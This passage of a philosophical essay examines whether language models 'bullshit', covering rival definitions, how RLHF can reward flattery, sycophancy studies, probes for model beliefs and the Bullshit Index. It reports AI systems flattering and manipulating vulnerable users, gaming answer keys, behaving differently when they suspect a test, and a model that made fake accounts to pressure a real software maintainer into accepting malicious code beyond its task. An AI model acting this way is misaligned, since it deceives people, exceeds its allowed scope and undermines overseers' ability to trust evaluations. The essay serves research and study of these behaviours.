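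A more serious worry is that a check might make no difference. A chatbot could draft an answer, run a search and then send the draft whatever the search turned up. To find out, a tester could alter the search results, for example by changing the date of a battle, and see whether the answer changed too. This would be Stokke and Fallis's test with search results in place of beliefs, and it works whether or not the machine has a mind. (The Bullshit Index in *Machine Bullshit* similarly compares a model's claims with its apparent beliefs.)

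Answers from memory are harder to classify. A person who says from memory that Paris is the capital of France isn't bullshitting. If assessing a claim required an outside check, people would be bullshitting mindlessly most of the time. But if stored information is enough, a model that has learned the capitals of Europe may also count as assessing its answer without searching, provided that this information determines the answer. Fisher thinks that plain word prediction involves no assessment, but finding out how a model arrives at its next word requires experiments.

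### Judging the product

In *Further into Bullshit*, Cohen argues that at least some bullshit doesn't depend on the state of mind of the person who produced it. Frankfurt holds that something is bullshit because a bullshitter produced it, but Cohen points out that people can produce rubbish in almost any state of mind, including a sincere one. His examples were the followers of the French Marxist Louis Althusser, whose writings had struck him as deep when he was young. He considered some of them honest thinkers but came to believe that much of what they wrote was bullshit because nobody could make it clear without turning it into a different claim.

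According to Prospect, Frankfurt replied that Cohen never defines "clear". A bigger difficulty in applying Cohen's account to language models is that their worst inventions, such as the story about John Major and the pond, are usually quite clear. Cohen allowed that other faults, such as very bad arguments, could also make a text bullshit, but he didn't work out a general account of them.

Cova defines a claim as bullshit if it seems to make an interesting contribution to some inquiry, but a minimally competent person who looked more closely would find it much less interesting. He borrows a cartoon in which a diner orders "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and gets sardines in oil. The name is accurate enough for an experienced diner to guess what was coming, but it is bullshit because it makes the dish sound like so much more than sardines. Looking closely means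 asking what a claim means and checking it against easily available information, so a bold scientific hypothesis isn't bullshit just because somebody disproves it after years of work.

This definition applies easily to machines. Cova notes that psychologists studying pseudo-profound bullshit have used sentences that a program generated at random, and that accounts based on a speaker's indifference struggle to explain why those sentences are bullshit. The definition fits less well when a chatbot makes up something dull. An invented closing time for a library is neither surprising nor illuminating, so it doesn't meet Cova's criteria for an interesting claim, but someone who relied on it and found the library closed may still want to call it bullshit.

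David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan (2025), whose argument Wyatt sets out, give three reasons to judge a language model by what it produces. First, models that developers have tuned for correctness seem to track the truth, so complete indifference to the truth can't explain why some of their answers are bullshit, but faults such as falsity, exaggeration and shallowness can. Second, this approach avoids comparing a model to a careless person, who could have cared. Third, it doesn't condemn good answers along with bad ones.

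Wyatt presented a detailed version of this approach at a philosophy conference in New Zealand in July 2026. He calls an assertion bullshit if someone or something offers it as a contribution to an inquiry and it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. He uses two cases to show that this definition counts only some chatbot output as bullshit. In one, he asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on deflationary theories of truth, and it lists five that don't exist. In the other, he asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to review his draft as a tough referee would, and it finds serious flaws that he had missed.

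The table below applies the definitions discussed so far, and two more that Cova describes, to both cases. Andrew Johnson (2010) holds that people bullshit when another interest displaces their interest in the truth and they have no good excuse. Victor Moberger (2020) replaces indifference with carelessness, so a sincere astrologer who never checks her claims can be bullshitting. The verdicts assume that the same model produced both texts, that it has no goals or beliefs, and that it didn't look anything up.

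| Definition | What makes it bullshit or bullshitting | Fabricated reading list | Useful referee report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt's full account | Indifference to truth that the speaker hides | No | No |
| Soft bullshit | No concern for truth | Yes | Yes |
| Stokke and Fallis, 2017 | Answering without concern for what the evidence suggests | Yes, if a model can answer a question | Yes, on the same condition |
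| Stokke and Fallis, 2025 | The speaker would say it whatever she believed | No verdict without beliefs | No verdict without beliefs |
| Johnson | Another interest displaces interest in truth | No | No |
| Moberger | Lack of care about truth | Yes, if something incapable of care can lack it | Yes, on the same condition |
| Fisher | A request for facts and an unassessed reply | Yes | Yes, if asking for criticism is asking for facts |
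| Cohen | Nobody can make the text clear | No | No |
| Cova | It seems interesting but deflates on inspection | Yes | No |
| Gunkel and Coghlan | Faults such as falsity or shallowness | Yes | No |
| Wyatt | It furthers none of the inquiry's aims | Yes | No |

Only the last three definitions classify the list as bullshit but not the report, as most users probably would. The definitions that depend on the speaker's mind can't distinguish the two, because a model without a mind has no concern for the truth when it writes either one.

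But Wyatt's definition is very broad. Suppose a woman who has lived in a town for thirty years directs you to a pharmacy, not knowing that it closed down that morning. Under it, her answer counts as bullshit because it furthers none of your aims. Cova's inspector would probably not call it bullshit, because he also asks whether a claim rests on reasonable evidence.

A product can also be good by luck. If a chatbot made up five titles and all five happened to belong to real and relevant articles, the list would be useful, so it wouldn't be bullshit on Wyatt's account. Frankfurt's comparison with a counterfeit was meant for this kind of case. Wyatt can reply that the chatbot was still *bullshitting*, which he defines as carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not.

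The process is hard to identify. Suppose a chatbot answers 900 ordinary questions and makes up 2% of the answers, then answers 100 requests for obscure references and makes up 70% of those. If the process is answering questions, 88 of its 1,000 answers are fabricated, or about 9%, and the chatbot isn't bullshitting, but if the process is supplying obscure references, the rate is 70% and it is bullshitting. Wyatt says that whether something is a bullshitter depends on the context, but someone still has to choose how narrowly to define the context.

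Trevisan and colleagues tried to measure bullshit from the text alone. They gave ChatGPT the titles of 1,000 articles from the journal *Nature* and had it write an article for each. Two programs, one using the words and the other their context, then learned to tell its versions from the originals perfectly. But ChatGPT wrote all of the fakes and none of the originals, so the programs may have learned to recognise its style. The task also left ChatGPT little choice but to make up results, since nobody can honestly report the results of an experiment from its title. The researchers say only that their measure might be legitimate.

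### What goes missing with the goal

Frankfurt's bullshitter deceives people about what he is up to. A system without goals isn't up to anything, so it can mislead people but can't deceive them in this sense. Routledge thinks the concept loses its moral force without an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a part doesn't care whether his lines are true, but he isn't bullshitting. Hicks and his colleagues can point to Fania Pascal, who probably wasn't trying to deceive Wittgenstein. But Pascal could have been more careful, and it makes no sense to criticise something for carelessness if it is incapable of taking care.

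Blame is also harder to place. In their popular article, Hicks and his colleagues warn that treating programs as agents may shift blame away from the people who make and use them. They intend this as a reason to stop saying that chatbots "hallucinate", but "bullshitter" names a blameworthy agent and seems at least as likely to shift blame. A chatbot can easily appear to take the blame, as in an example from Magnus and colleagues. A user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that an earlier wrong answer had cost him $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and wanted to help make things right, before it had learned what the question was. Copilot couldn't be at fault in the way a person can, but the people who make and use chatbots can still be negligent. A company that puts an unchecked chatbot on a medical helpline deserves blame for doing so, whether or not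 the chatbot's answers count as bullshit.

The label has practical effects too, especially in universities. People read Hicks and his colleagues' paper more than 400,000 times in the weeks after it came out in June 2024, according to Times Higher Education. Routledge says the group hoped the paper would discourage students from using chatbots, and cites a survey in which 88% of undergraduates had used generative AI for an assessment in 2025, up from 53% a year earlier. The label clearly didn't stop students' use of generative AI from spreading, though these figures don't rule out some effect.

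In his longer journal article, Routledge argues that calling all chatbot output bullshit undermines efforts to reduce the harm chatbots do. He thinks universities should teach students to question particular answers, and he suggests narrower terms such as "botsplaining" for confident explanations with no basis and "botlicking" for flattery. Flenady and Sparrow, who oppose using chatbots as tutors, complain that their critics too readily dismiss such opposition as an irrational fear of change. Routledge's objection is strongest against soft bullshit, which covers every answer. It is much weaker against Cova's or Wyatt's definition, since a student using either would have to examine each answer to see whether it was bullshit.

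Perhaps the greatest loss is the ability to predict when a system will say something false. Shanahan and colleagues describe a dishonest car dealer who misleads each buyer about whatever that buyer doesn't know, so anyone who understands his aim can guess what he will lie about. But knowing that a system has no concern for truth lets you conclude only that it may be wrong. Hicks and his colleagues' argument from prediction can't solve this problem, because it assumes that ChatGPT has the goal of a hard bullshitter.

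Suppose the mattress shop's chatbot gives forty false answers, each of which makes a sale either more or less likely. If its errors were unrelated to sales and equally likely to go either way, about twenty would help the shop, and the chance of thirty-six or more doing so would be about one in eleven million. A customer who knew that the chatbot's errors mostly helped sales would be most suspicious when it praised a mattress. Knowing only that it was indifferent to truth would give the customer no reason to doubt its praise more than anything else it said.

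Even a result this lopsided wouldn't prove that the chatbot wanted to sell mattresses. It might have learned the pattern from advertisements, which rarely contain errors that make the product look worse. Ward and colleagues' test would help separate these explanations. The shop could tell the chatbot that a customer had already paid and couldn't return the mattress, and see whether the errors in the mattress's favor stopped.

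## Do chatbots aim at their audience's approval?

Hicks and his colleagues write about ChatGPT without separating the base model from the assistant developers build from it. A 2024 online reply to their paper argued that the difference is crucial. It claimed that a base model isn't indifferent to truth, because it has to predict text by people who have beliefs and want things from their readers, and that human feedback then pushes the model towards influencing its own readers.

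Suppose the training text includes emails from a landlord to a prospective tenant. The flat is damp, and the landlord hopes the tenant will sign before she finds out. A network will predict his next sentence better if it has information about the damp, what the tenant has noticed and what the landlord wants. Much human writing is like this, so training should favour networks that can distinguish between what is true, what a writer believes and what he wants others to believe.

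This is a good reason to expect base models to contain information about truth. But it doesn't follow that such a model *cares* about falsity, which is the reply's other claim. Facts help the network predict text only where the text depends on them. Predicting the landlord's words perfectly also doesn't require wanting the tenant to sign, because her answer is just more text to predict.

In RLHF, by contrast, people read the model's own answers, and their reactions change its weights. If training gives a chatbot an aim directed at its listeners, this stage is a likely source. The reply concludes that Hicks and his colleagues were right to suspect ChatGPT of hard bullshit but gave the wrong reasons, since they hardly discuss RLHF.

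### How ratings can favour flattery

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, imagine a chatbot telling a user that strong clinical evidence supports using a supplement to treat anxiety. The claim is false, but the user seems to believe it. Some made-up numbers show how human ratings could produce this answer.

Suppose that raters prefer an accurate answer to an otherwise similar inaccurate one 70% of the time, and an answer that agrees with the user to an otherwise similar one that doesn't 75% of the time. The reward model turns these preferences into scores. On the usual formula, accuracy adds ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, to an answer's score, and agreement adds ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. If these effects add up, then whenever the user is wrong, a false answer that agrees with them scores about 0.25 points higher than an accurate one that doesn't,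 which corresponds to raters preferring the false answer about 56% of the time.

Reinforcement learning can turn this slight preference into a strong tendency. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model has strength β, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's score, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If β is 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, the odds after training are about 12 to 1 in favour of the falsehood. The model then flatters a mistaken user about 93% of the time, even though the raters were almost evenly split.

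The same process can also favour the truth. If the raters had been more careful and preferred accuracy 80% of the time, the truth would have outscored the falsehood by 0.29 points, and the model would have told the truth about 95% of the time. So DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, overstates his case when he claims that RLHF creates rewards in which "truth carries no gradient". Truth affects the reward whenever raters notice it or happen to like it. His claim that raters often reward confidence and polish instead is better supported. In one study he cites, evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to doctors' answers for their quality and empathy, but nobody separately assessed the answers' accuracy.

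People can also prefer a model that is misleading them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory. Participants whose model argued for the theory rated the model as more informative and more collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those whose model debunked the theory. Because the participants started out unsure, the difference can't be explained by the model agreeing with a firm opinion they already held. Training on those ratings might well have rewarded the misinformation.

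The models in these experiments misled people because the researchers instructed them to. When the researchers told them to give only accurate information, they became much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to do so. The results are therefore better evidence of raters' preferences than of the models' goals.

The arithmetic shows only how often a chatbot gives each answer after training, and a simple habit of agreeing could produce the same frequencies as a wish for approval.

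### Sycophancy

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become so flattering that it endorsed users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In early trials, users had seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers felt that it was slightly off.

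This is about the closest thing we have to a natural experiment on the arithmetic above. The company gave users' approval more weight and got a more flattering model. But several things changed at once, and we can't tell from the episode whether the model was pursuing approval or had only picked up a more gushing style.

Other companies' models had the same problem. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that the 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They were also more willing to use the model again and rated its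 replies as better, so training on such ratings would reinforce sycophancy.

An earlier study complicates the claim that RLHF is to blame. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models short biographies of users with clear political or philosophical views, then asked for the models' own opinions. Larger models tended to give the answer the user would like, about as much before RLHF as after it. A base model hasn't been trained on raters' approval, so it has presumably learned from human conversations that people tend to talk to others who agree with them. RLHF may therefore strengthen, or fail to remove, a tendency that training on prediction alone had already produced.

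Shi and colleagues distinguish three reasons a chatbot might agree with a user's false claim about a supplement. It may lack accurate information. It may have better information but agree because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false claim serves. They call the last case strategic deception and require evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the user as a way to advance it, and chooses its answer for that reason. They think most current sycophancy is probably a by-product of training rather than strategic deception, although either could produce the same words.

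One way to test whether a chatbot agrees out of habit or because it wants approval would be to change what the listener likes. A user could thank the chatbot each time it corrects her, show irritation each time it praises her, and then say something false. A chatbot that agrees out of habit would still tend to agree, whereas one that wants her approval should correct her. It would be best not to tell the chatbot that she dislikes flattery, because then it could change its behaviour just by following an instruction.

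A chatbot's giving way to an objection is weaker evidence that it aims at approval than it seems. DeVilling describes a chatbot that, when asked the time in Tokyo, replied that it was 3:47 pm. When the user pointed out that it had no access to a clock, it immediately apologised and agreed. It shouldn't have made up the time, but the user was right, so an honest speaker would also have backed down. To find out whether the truth of the objection mattered, one would also have to raise a false objection, for instance by telling a chatbot with access to a clock that it has none.

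*SycEval*, a 2025 study by Aaron Fanous and colleagues, did something similar with questions in mathematics and medicine. When the researchers objected to answers by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the models changed their answers in 58% of cases, and the study counted these changes as sycophantic. But in about 44% of cases the model changed from a wrong answer to a right one, and in only about 15% it changed from right to wrong. In many of the 44%, the objection may simply have helped the model find its mistake. The 15% is the better measure of telling users what they want to hear, though even there a plausible bad argument might have misled the model.

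### What a chatbot can tell about its user

Reading an audience requires information about it, and chatbots do seem to estimate who is talking to them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes on the internal activity of an open chatbot from Meta's Llama 2 family. During a conversation, the probes could detect the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and social class. When the researchers altered that activity, the chatbot's answers changed to suit a different kind of user, so it was apparently using those estimates.

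A model could use estimates of a reader's traits, such as age, for reasons unrelated to approval. A good teacher explains gravity differently to a child and to an engineer while being equally truthful to both. And because people write differently to children, tracking a reader's age would help a base model predict text. Estimates of what a particular listener will accept, reward or check matter more to the dispute about bullshitting.

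Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested this directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained small open models on feedback from simulated users. Most of these users gave low ratings to responses that encouraged harmful behaviour, but a vulnerable minority rated them highly. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and encourage them in harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else ordinary advice.

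A general habit of agreeing can't explain this, because a model that encouraged everybody would have lost approval from the other 98%. The trained model's replies depended on the user, as one would expect if it were managing its audience. But they might still have come from a set of learned rules, one for each kind of user, much as some female *Photuris* fireflies answer each kind of male with a different flash. The users were also simulated, and may have shown their weaknesses more clearly than real people do. It would be stronger evidence of aiming at approval if a trained model worked out how to exploit a user whose weakness was unlike any in its training.

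Examiners are an audience too, and some recent models respond to them. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic had investigators use interpretability tools to study Claude Mythos 5.2 during simulated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, an internal sign that the model was treating the situation as a test appeared to shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect on the model's behavior. A model that suspects a test may be trying to impress the examiner, or it may have reasonably concluded that it doesn't need to give a refund because the customer isn't real. Researchers could suppress the internal sign and run the same task again to see whether the model became less scrupulous.

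*Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a training exercise in which Claude Fable 5.2 knew the published answer was wrong but sometimes gave the answer it expected to earn the reward. If the description is accurate, this is closer than ordinary flattery to what Shi and colleagues require, although the answer was checked against an answer key rather than judged by a person.

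### Measuring the pursuit of a goal

Some researchers have tried to measure how strongly a system acts as if it had a goal, instead of asking whether it has one. Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed one such measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). In the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance, it is based on how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that the system wants a particular thing.

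Their measure compares two ways of predicting a system's actions. The baseline gives every available action the same probability. The alternative gives more probability to actions that serve the supposed goal, to whatever degree best fits the system's behaviour. If there are *k* actions and the best-fitting prediction gives the chosen action probability *p*, the score is the average of log *p* − log(1/*k*).

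Suppose a chatbot always has two possible replies, only one of which will please the user. If it picks the pleasing reply half the time, supposing that it wants approval doesn't help predict its replies, and it scores 0. If it always picks the pleasing reply, it scores 1 bit per choice, the maximum with two options. If it picks the pleasing reply 90% of the time, it scores about 0.53 bits per choice.

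This example also shows how measuring only one goal can mislead. Suppose a chatbot always tells the truth, and its users are right 80% of the time and always like to be agreed with. It will please them 80% of the time and so score about 0.28 bits for wanting approval, although approval has no effect on its answers. A researcher who measured only this goal might conclude that the chatbot was a mild flatterer, but it scores a full bit for the goal of telling the truth. Researchers can avoid this mistake by testing the chatbot on questions where the user is wrong. It would never give the pleasing reply to those questions, so predictions that assumed it wanted approval would be worse than coin tosses.

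MacDermott and colleagues tried their measure in small simulated grid worlds. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues tested how fully language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic use the abilities they have. A model may be able to measure a block, compare several measurements and stack blocks into a tower, yet build a poor tower because it doesn't measure carefully. The researchers therefore tested these abilities separately, worked out how well the model should be able to do on the whole task, and compared this with how well it did.

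Most of the models fell short of what their abilities allowed. Each model's shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks that required gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan, and prompts meant to motivate or discourage the models made only a moderate difference. This counts somewhat against the view that a model's apparent effort depends entirely on the wording of the request. But the prompts still supplied the goals, which were about blocks. Neither study tested whether a chatbot wants its users to approve of it. One could test this by applying the same method to flattery, first checking whether a model can tell what a user wants to hear and then measuring how fully it uses this ability when nobody has asked it to please anyone.

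### The fake accounts

In July 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5 tried to win over a real person unconnected to its task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was assessing the model's hacking abilities. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and the safeguards that limit hacking in Anthropic's general-release models were off. In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

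AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but that no real-world harm resulted. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, adds that when the maintainer gave a warning, the model complained that it wasn't fair.

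This was audience management in the ordinary sense. The fake accounts were useful only if the maintainer took them for independent people, and the complaint about the warning reads like an appeal to the maintainer's sense of fairness. The messages look like lies, but some may also have been bullshit, since the model had the same reason to defend its code whether or not the code was good. If the model wanted anything, it wanted the maintainer's approval only as a step towards the flag, much as Frankfurt's orator needs applause only if he is running for office.

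The testers had told Mythos 5 to find the flag, but nobody had told it to win over a stranger. A sceptic can still blame the test for much of what the model did. According to The Record, AISI said in August that its "evaluation design choices and specific configurations" had enabled the behaviour to some degree. Constantin explains that a mistake in the instructions put the intended route to the flag off limits, so solving the challenge within the rules was very difficult and perhaps impossible. The model turned to the outside project only after its permitted attempts had failed.

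The mistake explains why the model needed another route, but not why it found one. Switching methods when the first is blocked is among the best behavioural signs of a goal, because a system with a fixed habit would be more likely to repeat itself or give up. But Mythos 5 may have learned, from its training text or from practice on hacking problems, that attackers who get stuck go after a supplier, in which case the change of route could itself be part of a habit. A good test would be to block each new route in turn and see whether the model kept finding different ones.

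Another explanation is that Mythos 5 thought it was playing a game. In its reasoning it called the people it was targeting "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. If it deceived them only because it thought they were imaginary, it should stop on learning that they are real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident with a simulated internet. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, or that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

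After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue, it kept attacking in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it usually stopped, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

These results are strong evidence against the excuse that it was only a game, at least if the model's answers reflect what it was acting on. Whether the maintainer is real doesn't affect whether deceiving him will lead to the flag, so a system that cared only about the flag would have no reason to stop. An order not to attack changes the task, and Mythos 5 usually obeyed it. Both results fit a goal of completing the assigned task better than they fit a wish to be liked or to do harm.

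Järviniemi and colleagues reach a similar view from the model's excuses. When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave invalid reasons for thinking that he wasn't. For example, it inferred that he must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid reason, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested. All 15 types supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to carry on. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, but they had little information about the model's training and admit that their evidence is indirect.

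To find out how common the behavior was, they then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with its own permitted target. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason stated in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
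| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5 behaved this way across many different scenarios, so one badly configured test doesn't explain it. GPT-5.5's 0% is less reassuring than it looks, because the model mostly held back when it expected the attack to be difficult. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it said its tool results were fabricated, so it may have been attacking people it correctly believed were imaginary.

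The low rates of Anthropic's later models are ambiguous too. Mythos 5 considered that someone might be testing its alignment (whether it respects the limits it has been given) in only 2% of runs, while the later models suspected a test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models behave better or have become better at recognising such tests. If a model holds back only because it thinks its testers are watching, the testers are the audience it is managing. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need a simulation that the later models mistake for real work.

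Another experiment would show whether Mythos 5 wanted the maintainer's approval for anything beyond getting the flag. The researchers could give the model the flag while it was still pressing the maintainer to accept its code, following Ward and colleagues' idea of guaranteeing an outcome. If the model then stopped messaging the maintainer, it had wanted the approval only as a means of getting the flag.

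## Do language models use what they know when they mislead?

A language model could have information about the truth without using it, or use it without caring about the truth. Suppose a shop assistant tells you that a mattress contains no latex, although its label says that it does. If she has read the label, she has the information. If she would have told you something else had the label been different, she is using it. If it bothers her to say something false even when you will never find out, she cares about the truth. But she could ignore the information, or use it only to work out which falsehoods are safe to tell. Similarly, evidence that a model has information about the truth doesn't establish that this information affects its answers, and evidence that it does affect them doesn't establish that the model cares about the truth.

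### Reading truth from a model's activity

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which dozens of layers then revise using the earlier tokens. To find out whether these numbers contain information about truth, researchers feed the model sentences they know to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". They record the numbers at the end of each sentence, when the model has processed all of it, and train a probe to turn them into a score between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The probe receives only these numbers, so if it also scores sentences on a new topic correctly, the numbers must contain something that correlates with truth.

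In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell got fairly impressive results this way. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the method on an early LLaMA model from Meta and found that it failed on negated statements. After training on other topics, their probes classified about 82% of scientific statements correctly, but only about 40% when the statements were negated, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". That is worse than guessing at random. Training on many more sentences, including some negated ones, raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18% on the negated statements, so these probes had apparently learned something more complicated than that, though it wasn't truth.

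Levinstein and Herrmann think this problem is hard to avoid, because researchers can train a probe only on sentences whose truth they are sure of. Such sentences also tend to be widely believed, easy to look up and acceptable to say in public. A probe that detected whether a sentence is commonly believed would do nearly as well on them as one that detected whether it is true. This confusion would be especially harmful in the dispute about bullshitting, because a flatterer needs to know what people commonly believe, and researchers might find that information in a model and report it as information about the truth.

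Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method in 2022 that doesn't need sentences labeled as true or false. It looks for scores that behave like probabilities, so that the scores for a sentence and its negation, *p* and *n*, add up to 1 and aren't both 0.5. Training reduces (1 − *p* − *n*)² + min(*p*, *n*)². Levinstein and Herrmann's probes brought this almost to zero but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. Most had learned to detect the word "not". At one layer, they gave sentences without it an average score of 0.99 and sentences with it 0.01. Disguising the grammar better might fix that, but many other properties follow the same rule. For example, the probability that a claim is both true and commonly believed adds up to 1 with the probability that it isn't.

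Even a probe that tracked the truth perfectly might not reveal what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle gives stock tips that are always wrong. Reversing the tips produces excellent forecasts, but the uncle doesn't believe them, since he buys shares according to his original tips. A probe may likewise extract information that the model never uses. Levinstein and Herrmann treat whether language models have beliefs as an empirical question, and point out that a system will often need to track the truth to achieve something else.

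More recent work has tested whether models use the information that probes detect, as well as whether the probes are accurate. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) applies four standards from Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across topics, and use. In large models, the probes were highly sensitive to truth, and training them on varied sentences gave consistent results across topics. Shifting a model's activity along a direction a probe had found reliably changed the model's later behaviour, so the model was using that information. Coherence was only moderate, so the old objection about negation still has some force.

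Other researchers infer a model's beliefs from its answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) treats a model's answers as a belief only if it answers several related questions consistently, which larger models do more often. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin (2026) tried to summarise a model's answers as a single degree of belief and use that number to predict its responses to new prompts. This worked better for more capable models, and Smolin concludes that it is useful to describe highly capable ones as having beliefs. Dennett's intentional stance similarly attributes beliefs to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

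A model's beliefs are harder to read when it is misleading someone. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that many tests of lie detectors used models trained to say false things, and that these models often didn't believe the opposite of what they said. They therefore built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could verify in the models' written reasoning. When a prompt asked for lies, all four of their detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 models, every detector that relied on internal activity or token probabilities became much less accurate. A judge that read the models' reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, but this was partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that appeared in that reasoning. There is now good evidence that large models have information about what is true, but nobody can yet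 use that information to say with confidence that a particular answer is a lie.

### The Bullshit Index

*Machine Bullshit*, by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues at Princeton and Berkeley, asks how far a model's claims depend on its beliefs. To estimate a belief, the researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question about whether a statement is true and take the probability it gives to that answer. They then see whether the model affirms or denies the statement when talking to a user. The Bullshit Index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between beliefs and claims:

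*r* = ((μ₁ − μ₀)/σ) × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it affirms, μ₀ is its average belief in those it denies, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements it affirms.

Suppose the mattress shop's chatbot gives five statements about a mattress a probability of 0.9 and five others a probability of 0.1, so σ is 0.4. If it is honest, it affirms the first five and denies the rest. Then μ₁ − μ₀ is 0.8, and *r* is (0.8/0.4) × 0.5 = 1. If it reverses every answer, *r* is −1. If it affirms four statements from each group, the average probability is 0.5 both for the statements it affirms and for those it denies, so *r* is 0.

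| What the chatbot affirms | Correlation | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| The five statements it believes (honest) | 1 | 0 |
| The five it disbelieves (consistent liar) | −1 | 0 |
| Four of each (bullshitter) | 0 | 1 |
| All five it believes and four it disbelieves (salesman) | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The consistent liar scores 0 because its claims depend on its beliefs as closely as an honest speaker's do. Few people lie that consistently. The salesman in the last row tells the truth about every good feature, lies about four faults and admits one. He scores 0.67 although he knew he was lying each time, so a high score doesn't rule out lying. If he had admitted no faults, the correlation couldn't have been calculated, because there would have been no denials to compare. By Stokke and Fallis's test for being guided by the truth, he is probably bullshitting as well, since he would have praised the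 mattress whatever he believed.

A low score doesn't rule out bullshitting either. Suppose a flatterer tells customers whatever they hope to hear, and their hopes happen to match his beliefs 90% of the time. The correlation between his beliefs and his statements is 0.8, and his index is only 0.2, though he never considers whether anything he says is true.

Liang and colleagues used 1,200 simulated shopping conversations to measure the effect of RLHF. The customer sees the prices of three products and asks for a particular feature, and the assistant has product information that the customer can't see. In the three versions of each conversation, the assistant was told that the cheapest product had the feature, that it lacked the feature, or nothing either way. The researchers compared two small open models from Meta before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The table shows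 how often one of them, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the assistant was told | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The results for Llama-2-7b were similar, with the Bullshit Index rising by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The model's answers to the multiple-choice questions had not become correspondingly less accurate, so Liang and colleagues conclude that it had become more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it.

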